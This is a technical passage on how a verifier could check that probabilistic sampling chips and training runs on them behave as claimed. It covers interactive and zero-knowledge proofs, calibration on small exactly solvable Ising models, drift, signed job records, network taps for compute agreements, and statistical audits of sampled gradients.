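In the two-p-bit model, the distance from uniform is 0.394, so a prover who answers "chip" for (+1, +1) and "reference" for everything else is right 69.7% of the time. If the distributions are identical, no prover can do better than 50%. A correct answer reveals very little, because it only repeats a coin flip that the verifier already knows. Canonne and colleagues built on this idea a protocol that gives an honest verifier practically no information beyond the claim itself.

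This doesn't fit the usual audit, in which a chip's owner wants to show that the samples match the declared distribution. The game can't show that, because an owner who deliberately guesses at random will score 50% whether or not the chip is correct. The owner could at most prove that the samples differ from those of a particular shortcut, such as a run with a tenth of the sweeps, if the verifier can simulate that shortcut.

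The protocol suits an accuser much better. A rival, a researcher or a former employee who has found a fault could take the prover's role, as in the game that Bhatnagar and colleagues devised for chains that haven't converged. In the earlier example, the operator sets the last of 100 p-bits to the product of the others. An accuser who knows this multiplies the first 99 values and compares the product with the last. They always match in a chip sample but only half the time in a random configuration, so the accuser guesses the source correctly in 75% of rounds. After 100 rounds, a verifier who requires at least 63 correct guesses has less than a 1% chance of a wrong verdict in either direction.

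The verifier still needs a trusted source of reference samples, which may not exist for a slowly mixing Ising model. It also needs genuine samples from the chip, a requirement shared by every proof about a distribution, including Herman and Rothblum's. If the operator supplies samples from a good simulator instead, the proof will be correct about the simulator but not about the chip. Canonne and colleagues suggest that a secure commitment made in advance could provide a few trusted samples, which is more realistic for a hundred samples than for √N. If no accuser comes forward, the chip may still have a fault that nobody has found.

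### Two parties who contradict each other

An opponent can also help the verifier calculate quantities that are too large to compute directly. In *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026), a weak verifier questions two powerful provers. At least one of them is honest, but the verifier doesn't know which. The protocol lets the verifier find the exact sum of a function over all n-bit strings, and the partition function is such a sum.

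In the two-p-bit model, Z is 6.960. Suppose the operator claims it is 8.000. The verifier asks the operator to split the total into a sum over configurations with the first p-bit at +1 and a sum over those with it at −1. The correct sums are 5.088 and 1.872. The operator's two numbers must add up to 8.000, so at least one must be false. Suppose the operator gives 6.128 and 1.872. The honest rival points to 6.128, and the operator must split it again, perhaps into 5.521 for (+1, +1) and 0.607 for (+1, −1). The rival points to 5.521. This covers only one configuration, so the verifier computes exp(1.5) itself, gets 4.482 and rejects the claim.

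Each round fixes one more p-bit, so a dispute over the 10³⁰ terms for 100 p-bits takes 100 rounds, and the verifier evaluates only one term. It then swaps the roles and questions the rival's claim in the same way. Canetti and colleagues show that the verifier's work grows only polynomially with n and with the number of digits the parties use.

A verifier could use the same method for the mean of a p-bit or the correlation between two p-bits, since each is one such sum divided by Z. The test by Daskalakis and colleagues needs these as reference values but can't compute them in general.

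The two parties can also help the verifier draw a correct sample without a sampling chip. The verifier picks a random number between 0 and Z, and the parties find the configuration at which the running total of exp(−energy) passes that number. In the two-p-bit model, the running totals are 4.482, 5.088, 5.311 and 6.960, so a random number of 5.2 selects (−1, +1), the third configuration in the table. The verifier uses the halving protocol to check the totals on either side of the random number. The operator can't choose the sample, because the verifier's random number determines it.

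The difficulty is how much the provers must compute. An honest party must know the exact sum for every half that comes up, and the general method is to add up all 2ⁿ terms. This is feasible for 40 p-bits, with about 10¹² terms, but not for 100. An honest party with only a good estimate of Z would fail, because its numbers wouldn't match the final term exactly. Canetti and colleagues proved that for their main task, choosing the more accurate of two models, the provers need exponential time in general if certain standard logic problems are as hard as researchers believe. They also found special cases in which the provers can work quickly.

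Even a perfectly certified Z only gives the verifier the correct probabilities for the Ising model. The verifier still needs samples from the chip to check whether its outputs follow them.

Older protocols of this kind settle disputes about an entire computation, and one of them is in commercial use. The referee finds the first step where two servers' results differ and recomputes only that step. According to Canetti and colleagues, these protocols apply to fully specified deterministic computations. Woodcock and colleagues note that in one such protocol even the system calls that allocate memory must behave deterministically. Two thermal chips run by honest operators would produce different results almost immediately, and recomputing the disputed update wouldn't show that either operator had lied.

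### Zero-knowledge proofs and the origin of random bits

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, which would appeal to an operator who wants to keep its couplings secret. The statement is usually that a known program f, applied to a secret input x, gives the output y. Such a statement only makes sense if f always gives the same output for the same input.

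A program that uses random numbers can satisfy this requirement by treating them as another input, r, so the statement becomes y = f(x, r). The proof then covers all the arithmetic but doesn't show where r came from. In the earlier example of a digital p-bit, the rule gives −1 only if r is below −0.905, which happens 4.7% of the time when r is drawn fairly. An operator who wants −1 can choose r = −0.95 and prove, correctly, that the rule gives −1.

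With a thermal p-bit, the operator has no r to put into the proof. The operator can wait for the result and then make up an r that fits, below −0.905 for a result of −1 or above −0.905 for +1. The proof will be valid even if the chip is badly miscalibrated.

For digital p-bits, the parties can close this gap by generating r jointly, as described in the previous section, and including a commitment to it in the statement. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) suggest taking shared random numbers from a trusted third party or an unpredictable public value, such as a lottery result. They also calculated how much a verifier gains from being able to choose a sampler's random input. Suppose an operator claims that 30% of generated images have some property, and the verifier wants to detect an error of one percentage point. If the verifier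 can only request fresh samples, it needs about 10,000, ignoring constant factors, and no interactive proof can substantially reduce this number. If the sampler is a deterministic program and the verifier can choose its random input, the operator runs it about 10,000 times and the verifier repeats only about 100 of those runs.

Couteau and colleagues show that, with the operator's help, a verifier of a thermal chip needs to evaluate only about 100 of the 10,000 samples itself, though it still has to draw them all. This would save a lot of money if each evaluation required a human expert.

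Zero-knowledge proofs could also let a verifier check individual updates without seeing the operator's couplings. The operator could commit to the couplings and to a set of snapshots, then prove that the snapshots pass the tests for correct update probabilities. This works even though the chip is random, because the tests are deterministic arithmetic. As with any log, however, a simulator could have produced the snapshots instead of the chip.

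### Certified samples from a quantum computer

In *The Entire Quantum Computer on a Classical Leash*, Kalai, Khurana and Raizes (October 2026) solved a version of the problem for quantum machines. A client with only an ordinary computer chooses a quantum circuit, and an untrusted server runs it. If the server doesn't abort, the client receives a sample that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a correct one. The client doesn't have to calculate the output probabilities, as it would with cross-entropy benchmarking.

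The guarantee assumes that even quantum computers can't efficiently solve learning with errors, a problem about large systems of linear equations with small random errors added. It still holds if the server deliberately aborts some runs, because the samples from the remaining runs have the right distribution.

In earlier work by Chung and others, the server committed to many quantum states. The client tested all but one and used the remaining state for its sample. If one of a million states is bad, the chance that it escapes testing is one in a million, so halving the risk requires twice as many states. For a yes-or-no question, the client could repeat the procedure and take a majority vote, but no such vote can combine several doubtful samples into a reliable one.

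Kalai and colleagues avoid this limit by testing the same state that later supplies the sample. The server prepares a history state, which contains every step of the computation in superposition together with a clock, and commits to it. The client checks that each step follows from the one before, using a test that leaves a correct state intact, and then has the server measure the clock. If the clock shows the final step, measuring the rest of the state gives the sample. The procedure's error shrinks faster than the inverse of any fixed power of the security parameter, which sets the strength of the cryptography.

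A noisy classical chip can't replace the server. In a quantum computation of this kind, the circuit determines the state exactly, and randomness enters only at the measurement, so the client can test an object that encodes the whole distribution before any outcome exists. A thermal chip, however, is always in one particular configuration, and noise enters at every update. By the time it has a configuration to commit to, it has already drawn the sample, and the configuration doesn't record how likely the alternatives were.

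A quantum computer could sample an Ising model under this protocol, but then the customer would not need the thermal chip.

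## Examining the machine instead of its output

All the proofs in the previous section require samples that came from the chip. A verifier who can't get such samples remotely can examine the machine instead, much as an inspector checks a shop's scales by weighing known masses, sealing the case and returning the next year. In place of known masses, the verifier tests a sampling chip on problems small enough to solve exactly.

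### Problems with known answers

Four p-bits have only 16 configurations, so a verifier can compute the energy of each, calculate the partition function and work out each configuration's probability. The chip then runs for a set number of sweeps, and the verifier compares the fraction of sweeps the chip spent in each configuration with the correct probability. The KL divergence summarises the differences in one number.

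The measured divergence is almost never zero, even for a perfect chip. For n independent samples from K configurations, chance alone makes it about (K − 1)/(2n) on average. With 16 configurations and 10,000 samples, this is 0.00075 nats (0.0011 bits). Successive sweeps are correlated, which raises the figure by an amount that depends on the model. The verifier therefore simulates ideal p-bits many times, with the same starting configuration, update order and number of sweeps, and checks whether the chip's divergence falls within the range of the simulated runs.

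Wanless, Bandera and colleagues (2026) carried out every part of this test in *Bayesian inference with a polymer probabilistic computer*. Their machine has four p-bits made from a plastic film whose electrical resistance fluctuates at random. They used it to infer which of four chemicals were present from one noisy reading of four sensors. The sensors' responses determined the couplings, and the reading determined the biases. Each run lasted 10,000 sweeps, and they simulated 1,000 runs to find the range that should contain 95% of ideal results.

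All 21 hardware runs fell within the range. In the first nine, which used three sensor designs, 135 of the 144 measured frequencies were also within their individual 95% ranges, compared with an average of about 137 for an ideal machine. For nine further runs with new readings, the team recorded the exact answer and the permitted range before switching on the hardware. The divergences in these runs were between 0.0002 and 0.03 bits, depending on the task. In one run, sensor noise made "no chemicals" the most likely explanation, with probability 0.768, and left the true mixture with 0.093, so a correct sampler has to report the wrong mixture most of the time. The machine gave 0.766 and 0.093.

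The last three runs used an AND gate, whose output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Running freely, the machine spent 96% of its sweeps in valid rows of the truth table, the same share as ideal p-bits. The builders of an earlier magnetic machine had tested the same gate by adjusting the temperature in the Boltzmann formula until the formula matched their counts. A verifier shouldn't allow this, because a fitted temperature can hide excess noise in the chip. Wanless and colleagues cite a divergence of about 0.2 from the target for another magnetic network, which had five p-bits. Its builders gave no range for ideal p-bits, so the number could reflect a fault or too few sweeps.

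Passing 21 times is good evidence but not strong proof. An ideal machine has at least a one-in-three chance of doing so, and so does a machine with faults too small for 10,000 sweeps to reveal. With independent samples, a test of this size would usually catch an event whose probability is wrong by 2.5 percentage points. Catching an error of 0.1 points as reliably would take about six million samples.

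Other machines have had less complete tests. Melanson and colleagues compared the voltages of Normal Computing's eight-cell prototype with the intended Gaussian, including their skewness and kurtosis, which measure lopsidedness and the weight of the tails. These two measures matter because a distribution can have the correct covariances without being Gaussian. They also inverted the same 8×8 matrix on three boards built to the same design and got similar results. Comparing boards can expose the capacitor errors mentioned earlier, which vary from board to board, but not a mistake in the shared design, which would affect all three equally.

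Extropic gives no figure for how far the response curve of X0's p-bit departs from the ideal sigmoid. A customer would need that figure to decide how closely the results of a calibration test should match the sigmoid.

### From four p-bits to a full chip

Small errors add up as a chip grows. Suppose every p-bit should be fair, with an average of 0, but averages 0.01 instead. For four uncoupled p-bits, the total variation distance from the correct distribution is 0.0075, and a test with 10,000 samples would detect the fault about one time in ten. For the 269,568 p-bits of Z1, the same fault gives a distance of 0.99.

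A small test can also miss problems that only arise at scale. The polymer machine updates one p-bit at a time, and an ordinary computer calculates the influence of the others. On Z1, half the p-bits update at once and influence one another through wires. Thousands of simultaneous updates might disturb the supply voltage or heat part of the chip. A small test also can't show how well a big model mixes, because four p-bits can't form the large, rarely changing clusters that trap a big model.

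A verifier can test a whole chip with small problems by dividing it into blocks. Setting all couplings between 4×4 blocks to zero splits Z1 into 16,848 separate models of 16 p-bits. Each model has 65,536 configurations, few enough for a computer to list. When every block runs the same model, 1,000 snapshots provide 16.8 million samples and take about ten milliseconds to transfer. Any correlation between blocks indicates a fault, because nothing should connect them. Z1's longest connections don't fit in a 4×4 block, so the verifier has to repeat the test with blocks of other shapes.

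Long, narrow models can also be solved exactly. Z1's connections span at most four columns, so the calculation can move along a strip and keep track of only the last four columns. In a strip five p-bits wide, these columns have about a million possible configurations, however long the strip is. Strips let the verifier test how influence spreads over long distances, but a wide, strongly coupled model still has no exact answer for comparison.

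### Drift

A calibration result describes the chip at the time of the test. Between runs, the operating voltages of the polymer p-bits shifted by up to several hundred millivolts, and the strength of their noise changed by up to a factor of six. The range of control voltages over which a p-bit went from almost always 0 to almost always 1 was between 10 and 110 millivolts wide.

Wanless and colleagues corrected for this drift while the machine was running. After each update, the controller subtracts the intended probability of a 1 from the observed result. If a p-bit should be 1 with probability 0.7 and comes out 1, the difference is 0.3, and the controller shifts the control voltage to lower the next probability from 0.700 to 0.697. After a 0, it shifts the voltage the other way by a larger amount. The shifts cancel out on average when the p-bit is correctly calibrated, and bring it back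 within minutes when it has drifted. With these corrections, 15 consecutive runs over about 50 hours stayed within the ideal range.

The corrections make each result depend slightly on earlier ones, so the measured frequencies vary less than they would on an ideal machine. In simulations, this dependence added an error to the distribution 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the divergences measured after 10,000 sweeps. A verifier should be more concerned about who controls the correction software, because anyone who can change its target can change the distribution.

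Extropic's transistor p-bits also drift with temperature, because their currents depend exponentially on voltage, on a scale proportional to absolute temperature. Without compensation, a chip calibrated at 25°C and run at 60°C would behave as if every bias and coupling were about 10% too small. In the two-p-bit model, the first p-bit would be +1 with probability 0.710 instead of 0.731. Compensation takes energy. Extropic's noise circuit uses about 400 attojoules per random bit when hardened against manufacturing variation and drift, while a bare version would use about 75. Transistors also age, so the verifier should repeat the tests throughout the chip's life, at the temperatures where it does real work.

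An optical machine can monitor its own noise source. *Self-correcting High-speed Opto-electronic Probabilistic Computer* (Aboushelbaya, Möslein and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype from the British company Quantum Dice that sends laser light to a beam splitter with a detector on each side. Each photon goes one way or the other at random. If n photons arrive and the splitter is even, the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of √n, and their sum is n. The machine can therefore use the difference as its source of randomness and calculate the expected spread from the sum.

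With a million photons, for example, the difference exceeds 1,000 about 15.9% of the time. If the laser dims by 19%, this falls to 13.3%. The dimming shows up in the sum, and lowering the threshold from 1,000 to 900 restores the original probability. The calculation needs no assumptions about the laser, but it relies on the detectors and electronics. Aboushelbaya and colleagues compared the response curves of four physical p-bits with the ideal sigmoid, but didn't report testing a joint distribution. The machine creates 64,000 p-bits by reusing those four sources in turn, so correlations between successive readings of one source could become correlations between p-bits.

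### Why tests for random number generators don't fit

Cryptographers have long tested physical noise sources, and the main US standard for this is NIST SP 800-90B, published in 2018. It measures a source by its min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the most likely outcome, so a fair coin has one bit per flip. A laboratory estimates the min-entropy from at least a million consecutive readings. It then restarts the device 1,000 times and records 1,000 readings after each restart to check that the device doesn't produce similar sequences each time.

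The standard also requires health tests that run while the device is in use. The repetition count test raises an alarm when the same value occurs too many times in a row. For a source with H bits of min-entropy per reading and a false-alarm probability of α, the limit is

1 + ⌈−log₂(α) / H⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With α = 2⁻²⁰, a fair coin triggers the alarm after 21 identical results. The adaptive proportion test takes the first value in a block of 1,024 readings and counts how often it occurs in the block. For a fair coin, the alarm level is 589.

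These tests are meant to detect a source that has become too predictable, because predictability endangers an encryption key. They rely on the source behaving in roughly the same way over time and on its designer having described it honestly. A cryptographic pseudo-random generator passes them, and much simpler generators can too. The prototype built by Melanson and colleagues used 16-bit linear-feedback shift registers to generate its noise. A single such register never produces more than 16 identical bits in a row, so it can't trigger the repetition alarm, even though its entire sequence repeats after at most 65,535 bits.

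A p-bit, by contrast, often has to be predictable. In the two-p-bit model, when the second p-bit is +1, the first should be +1 with probability 0.953. After any +1, the chance of 20 more in a row is 38%, so a test set for fair coins would raise an alarm almost at once. Setting the test for the p-bit's true min-entropy of 0.07 bits raises the limit to 287 identical values in a row. But if the p-bit then loses its connection and behaves like a fair coin, the test will almost certainly never raise an alarm, because the p-bit has become less predictable. In a real job, the correct probability also changes whenever a neighbour flips.

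The verifier should instead compare each result with the probability set by the p-bit's inputs, as the snapshot tests do. This also works better for fair p-bits. If a p-bit that should be +1 half the time is +1 in 53% of readings, a direct comparison shows a deviation of four standard deviations after about 4,400 readings. The adaptive proportion test would take about 850,000 readings on average to raise an alarm. Its designers had no reason to make it more sensitive, since a bit with that bias still has 0.92 bits of min-entropy per reading.

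False alarms are another problem on a large chip. If each of Z1's p-bits ran the repetition test at ten million updates per second, a chip full of fair p-bits would produce about 1.3 million false alarms per second. Even with α = 2⁻⁴⁰, it would produce roughly one per second. The verifier has to pool the results and set one false-alarm rate for the whole chip.

A machine can sample well even when its raw noise is correlated over time. In the polymer devices, voltage readings 63 milliseconds apart had correlations of between 0.35 and 0.93. But the controller compares each voltage with a running average of recent ones, and the resulting p-bit states had the same correlations between sweeps as ideal p-bits. The verifier therefore has to test the updates as well as the noise that drives them.

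### Signed records of what the chip loaded

A good calibration doesn't help if the operator loads a different model, so the chip could contain a small digital circuit with a secret signing key. For each job, the circuit would compute a hash of the biases, couplings, clamps, number of sweeps, draw count and output. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any of them changes. The circuit would sign it, and anyone with the matching public key could check the signature. If each record also contained the hash of the one before, nobody could delete a record from the middle of the series unnoticed.

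The signing circuit has to read the couplings from the memory that controls the p-bits. If it only receives the values sent by the host computer, the operator can replace them after the circuit records them. The draw counter must also survive a power cut. For example, the chip can burn a tiny fuse at each start-up and include the number of burnt fuses in every count, so that it can't reuse old numbers after a restart.

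Calibration complicates the record because a coupling of 1 has no effect until something converts it into a voltage. An operator could halve every entry in the conversion table, and the chip would sample from a much flatter distribution even though the signed couplings were still correct. In Extropic's current system, the XTR-0 platform does the conversion. A signature made inside the X0 chip could cover only the voltages the chip receives, while one made elsewhere on the board could cover the intended probabilities but would require the verifier to trust the board. On a machine that corrects its own drift, the table changes throughout the job, so the record would need to include those changes too.

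### Guarding the chip or guarding the building

A signature can be trusted only if the circuit that makes it can be trusted. Baker and colleagues compare six largely independent layers of verification for AI agreements. The first uses security features inside the chips. Two more use equipment outside the chips: network taps that record data traffic and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

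Features inside the chip give the clearest view of its activity, but the verifier has to trust the supplier, and existing chips without them may need replacing. External equipment can be added to existing hardware, though much of it still needs development. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around both the internal and external layers until research makes substantial progress. The need to replace chips is a strong argument against relying on internal features for GPUs, since data centres are already full of GPUs. The argument is weaker for sampling chips because few exist and designers could still add a signing circuit to later models.

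The stronger objection is that rival states can't verify each other's chips. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites researchers who sabotaged circuits by changing only the dopants, the impurities that give a transistor its electrical properties. The layout stayed the same, and even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. P-bits may be especially vulnerable, because a small change in doping could shift their probabilities while looking like ordinary manufacturing variation.

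Cankaya therefore assumes that neither side trusts the other's chips. Network taps hash all data entering or leaving a group of servers. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a sealed facility inside the data centre. Computers trusted by the operator, the verifier and a third party each repeat the work there, and a result leaves only if they all agree. The parties need to inspect only simple parts, such as glass fibre splitters that send each side an identical copy of the signal.

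*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives a more detailed design for the tap. An operator could hide information in network message fields that the sender can fill freely. The tap overwrites these fields with numbers that both sides generate jointly by coin flipping.

### What still works on a sampling chip

The table compares how the main parts of these designs would work on GPUs and on sampling chips.

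| Part of the design | On GPUs | On sampling chips |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of all traffic | Fix what went in and came out | Work the same way, but need taps between host and chip |
| Repeating randomly chosen jobs | Gives an exact match | Gives an exact match only for the host's digital steps |
| A replay computer that isn't told the claimed answer | Can't fake a match | Can only provide averages for comparison |
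| Explaining all outgoing data | Possible by replay | Impossible for random samples |
| Power readings | Help show how much work the chips did | Mostly show the host's activity |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Work | Work |

Taps at the edge of the data centre would miss most of the sampling, because a host computer can generate couplings and use the samples without sending either outside. The taps would have to sit on the link to each chip. A cluster with a billion p-bits needs about 3,700 Z1 chips, and if every link ran at its assumed 25.6 gigabits per second, the taps would have to hash 95 terabits per second. That equals the traffic on 950 links running at 100 gigabits per second, a typical speed for a link at the edge of a data centre according to Cankaya and colleagues.

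The verifier can run some of the operator's jobs on a trusted sampling chip instead of re-executing them exactly. The chip receives the operator's inputs but not the results, and the verifier compares the two sets of averages. This comparison would catch an operator who loaded the wrong couplings or took too few samples, if the error changes the averages enough. Two chips from the same manufacturer may share a fault, however, which is why Cankaya asks for hardware from different supply chains. Until several companies make comparable chips, the independent reference will have to be a GPU or a digital p-bit machine.

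An operator can also hide data in random output, and can hide far more this way than by choosing among finished samples. The operator could replace samples of unbiased, uncoupled p-bits with encrypted data, and no efficient test would detect the substitution. At 25.6 gigabits per second, a single chip's link could carry the weights of a trillion-parameter model (two terabytes at 16 bits per weight) in just over ten minutes. The simplest defence is to keep raw samples inside the building and release only results computed from them.

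If customers need the samples themselves, a digital gateway could run a few more Gibbs sweeps on each one, using random numbers that both sides generate jointly. Correct updates leave the Boltzmann distribution unchanged, so correctly distributed samples would stay that way, while any hidden message would be garbled. However, fully erasing the message could take as many sweeps as mixing does, and the gateway would then be doing the sampling itself.

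The chip's low power use makes power readings less informative. At seven femtojoules per update and ten million sweeps per second, sampling on a Z1 would take about 19 milliwatts. All 3,700 chips in the cluster would together use 70 watts, a tenth of what a single H100 can draw. A meter on the building's supply would mainly show the host computers. A meter on each chip's own supply line might show whether the chip was running, but it wouldn't give a reliable count of sweeps because part of the power comes from a steady current. Low power use also makes a secret cluster harder to find.

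Any of these checks can fail because of a fault rather than a deliberate violation. Cankaya points out that a mismatch doesn't show which one caused it, and suggests that the parties agree in advance on how to investigate. Sampling chips make this harder, because an honest chip can drift or have an unlucky run. The agreement would have to specify how many failures justify repeating the test and how many justify opening the machine.

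### Making tests look like ordinary jobs

A machine can pass every test and still work incorrectly the rest of the time. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during those tests. The operator of a sampling chip could write similar software. Calibration jobs are easy to detect if they use only 16 p-bits, split the array into identical blocks or ask for exactly 10,000 samples.

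Suppose 1% of jobs are tests and the operator's software identifies 90% of them. If the operator cheats on every job the software doesn't flag, it will cheat on the other 10% of tests, which make up 0.1% of all jobs. Assuming each of these tests exposes the cheating, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching the operator within about 3,000 jobs. If the software identifies 99.9% of the tests, reaching the same chance takes about 300,000 jobs.

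On GPUs, the verifier can wait until the jobs have finished to choose what to check. Here, unrecorded draws are lost, so it has to prepare some tests in advance. During a real job, it can hide small solvable models in the unused part of the array, with couplings similar in size to those around them. It can also disguise a test by swapping the meaning of +1 and −1 for a random selection of p-bits. In the two-p-bit model, relabelling the first p-bit changes its bias from 0.5 to −0.5 and the coupling from 1 to −1. The four probabilities stay the same but belong to different configurations, so the verifier swaps the labels back afterwards. A test with n p-bits has 2ⁿ such versions, but the sizes of the couplings are the same in all of them, so the verifier should vary those too.

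A saboteur could also build a trap into the chip, making it give false samples only when the signs of 64 particular couplings match a secret pattern. A random test would trigger the trap with a probability of about 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so calibration would almost certainly miss it. A trusted gateway between the host and the chip could prevent someone who knew the pattern from choosing which signs reach the chip. In every job, it would swap the +1 and −1 labels of randomly chosen p-bits, then restore them in the output. This would also make a p-bit's fixed lean towards +1 largely cancel out over many jobs. Swapping labels wouldn't stop a trap that responds to the sizes of the couplings, because the gateway can't change those without changing the customer's model.

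## Checking a training run built on sampled gradients

The checks described so far take a chip's couplings as given and test whether its samples follow from them. Training sets those couplings. Parties to an agreement that limits AI training need to know how an operator arrived at a model's couplings, as does a customer who has paid for a certain amount of training.

### How a sampling chip learns

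A Boltzmann machine is an Ising model that learns its couplings and biases (together, its weights) from examples. Some of its p-bits are visible, meaning that they represent data, and the rest are hidden. Training alternates between two phases. In the positive phase, the host computer clamps the visible p-bits to a training example while the chip samples the hidden ones. In the negative phase, all the p-bits run freely. Each coupling then changes by

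ΔJᵢⱼ = ε (⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩data − ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩model)

The angle brackets stand for averages over the positive and negative phases, and ε is the learning rate, a small number. The difference in parentheses is the coupling's gradient, which measures how changing the coupling would affect the probability the model gives to the data. Biases follow the same rule, with the average of one p-bit in place of the pair correlation. The rule doesn't require calculating the partition function, because the free-running averages already contain its effect.

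Suppose both p-bits of the two-p-bit model are visible and agree in 95% of the training examples. Their correlation in the data is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, while the model's correlation at a coupling of 1 is 0.762. The gradient is the difference, 0.138, so a learning rate of 0.1 raises the coupling to about 1.014. If the biases stay fixed, the coupling stops rising at 1.47, where the model's correlation also reaches 0.90.

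Exact gradients require samples from equilibrium, but contrastive divergence, the usual method, estimates both averages from a limited number of sweeps. Amico and colleagues consider it well suited to their hardware because it takes very little computation beyond the sampling.

In *Training Deep Boltzmann Networks with Sparse Ising Machines* (2023), Niazi, Aadit and colleagues used sampled gradients to train a model with 4,264 p-bits and 30,404 weights on handwritten digits. For each update, their machine ran 2,000 sweeps clamped to each of 50 images, then 100,000 unclamped sweeps, and an ordinary processor calculated the new weights. After 120,000 updates, which took about 20 hours, the model recognised about 90% of the digits in a test set.

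### Who has trained on this hardware

That machine used digital p-bits with pseudo-random numbers. In *A CMOS Probabilistic Computing Chip With in-situ Hardware Aware Learning* (2025), Jhonsa, Whitehead and colleagues trained a chip to reproduce an AND gate and a full adder, which adds three bits. Its p-bits compute with analogue circuits, but their randomness also comes from digital pseudo-random generators. *CMOS + stochastic nanomagnets* (2023) describes a prototype that learned using physical randomness from magnetic devices, which controlled a digital chip. According to *Beyond Ground States* (2026), studies of in-place learning on p-bit hardware have not gone beyond single gates and full adders.

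Other groups have trained digitally for later use on such hardware. In *Generative thermodynamic computing*, Whitelam (2025) simulated a network of noisy continuous units and trained it on three images of digits, with the idea that someone could later build the learned couplings into a physical device. Amico and colleagues trained their compiled programs in software. Extropic apparently trained its Z1T language models digitally too, since it counts their training in floating-point operations and only estimates how they would run on Z1, though it doesn't name the machines it used. A verifier could therefore audit a Z1T training run with the replay methods for GPUs.

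Training on Z1 itself would show up in traffic between the host and the chip, because the host would have to load new weights after every update. Amico and colleagues say the chip stays efficient if this happens no more than about once a second. At that rate, 120,000 updates would take about 33 hours, and a network tap would record 120,000 sets of weights, each slightly different from the one before. A simulation that runs for hours with fixed couplings would not produce this pattern, although some legitimate programs also reload couplings often.

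A chip that calculated its own updates might not leave this trail. In *Symmetric Equilibrium Propagation for Thermodynamic Diffusion Training*, De (2026) proposes a rule in which the change to each coupling depends only on the two modules it connects. So far, De has tested the rule only in simulation, on a system with 64 variables.

### From checkpoints to single steps

Developers of large models regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights partway through training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes an audit scheme for AI data centres based on them. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of the run, with the training data, settings and checkpoints. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, ask for the transcript behind each snapshot and repeat parts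 of the training to confirm that the transcript leads to the snapshot. An undeclared run would leave snapshots that no valid transcript matches. Governments would also track chip sales, so that a developer couldn't train on chips the inspectors didn't know about.

Shavit presented this as a list of open problems rather than a finished system, and noted that many chips already in use lacked the necessary security features. The 2026 designs by Cankaya and colleagues, described earlier, address parts of the problem by recording hashes at network taps instead of relying on the chip's firmware, and by repeating the work in a sealed facility. Exact replay has also removed much of the uncertainty about whether two GPU results match.

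On a sampling chip, two honest runs end with different weights even if they start with the same weights and use the same data in the same order. If each average uses 10,000 independent samples, chance shifts each gradient by up to about 0.014, and the coupling by about 0.00004 at Niazi and colleagues' learning rate of 0.003. If nothing corrected these shifts, the same coupling would typically differ by about 0.02 between two runs after 120,000 updates. Training can also amplify small differences, for instance when early noise affects which hidden p-bit represents which image feature.

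The verifier therefore has to compare single steps, each starting from weights the operator has committed to. This means the operator has to save the weights at every step, whereas a developer using a GPU can save one checkpoint in a thousand and regenerate the rest by replay. For the digit model, the saved weights take up about 29 gigabytes at eight bytes per weight. A model that used every coupling and bias on a Z1 would need 2.3 terabytes for the same number of steps.

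### Auditing one step

For each step, the operator commits to the weights before and after the update, the batch of training examples, the number of sweeps and samples in each phase, and the measured averages. Niazi and colleagues also used momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, so their record would have to include the previous update. The recorded weights must be the host's precise values. Niazi and colleagues' host processor kept the weights in 64-bit precision but rounded them to the nearest 1/8 for the sampling hardware, so most single updates would not change the rounded weights.

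Once the commitments are in place, the verifier picks steps at random and runs a statistical test on their recorded averages. Only the averages need such a test. For every step, the verifier can check exactly that the new weights follow from the recorded averages and that the step starts where the previous one ended.

Suppose the operator used M = 10,000 independent samples in each phase, with 200 for each of 50 images in the positive phase. The standard error of a correlation c is at most √((1 − c²)/M), or 0.010 when c is near zero. A gradient is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is at most 0.014. The verifier draws another 10,000 samples per phase, and the difference between its gradient and the operator's should have a standard error of at most 0.020.

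For one coupling, the operator might report correlations of 0.310 with the data clamped and 0.220 with the hardware running free, a gradient of 0.090. The verifier measures 0.298 and 0.224, a gradient of 0.074. The two gradients differ by 0.016, which is less than one standard error, so the coupling passes. If the operator had reported a gradient of 0.190, the difference would be six standard errors.

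With 30,404 weights, some large differences will occur by chance. A limit of four standard errors would flag about two weights in every honest step. A limit of six would cause a false alarm in about 2% of 300-step audits, but it would miss errors of up to about 0.12.

To catch smaller errors, the verifier can apply the chi-squared test used earlier for Z1T layers to all the differences together. If the step was computed honestly, the sum of squares should be about 30,404. If the gradients' random errors were independent, the sum would vary by about 247, and an error of 0.004 in every gradient would raise it by nearly five times that amount. But the gradients come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated. The verifier should redraw a few steps many times to measure how much the sum varies.

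This sum also tests the claimed number of samples. If the operator used 1,000 samples per phase instead of 10,000, the average sum would be 5.5 times as large as expected. If the operator secretly used 40,000, it would be 0.625 times as large. Those extra samples could matter under a limit on computation. An operator can hide extra samples by adding artificial noise to the averages, but can't hide missing ones so easily.

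The verifier must use the same batch as the operator. Two random batches of 50 images can differ by around 0.2 in the correlation of a single pair of pixels, which is ten times the standard error of the comparison, so substituting different images is easy to detect. The audit can't show that the declared images were suitable for training, so the verifier must also inspect the data.

The test result also depends on which machine redraws the samples. The circuits on Jhonsa and colleagues' chip vary, so the team trained it in place to let the weights compensate. The same weights would produce different averages on another chip or in an ideal simulation, so an honestly computed step could fail the test. The verifier needs access to the original chip or a calibration record that lets a simulator reproduce its errors. Even the original chip may not be a fair reference if it has drifted since the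 training run.

### How many steps to check

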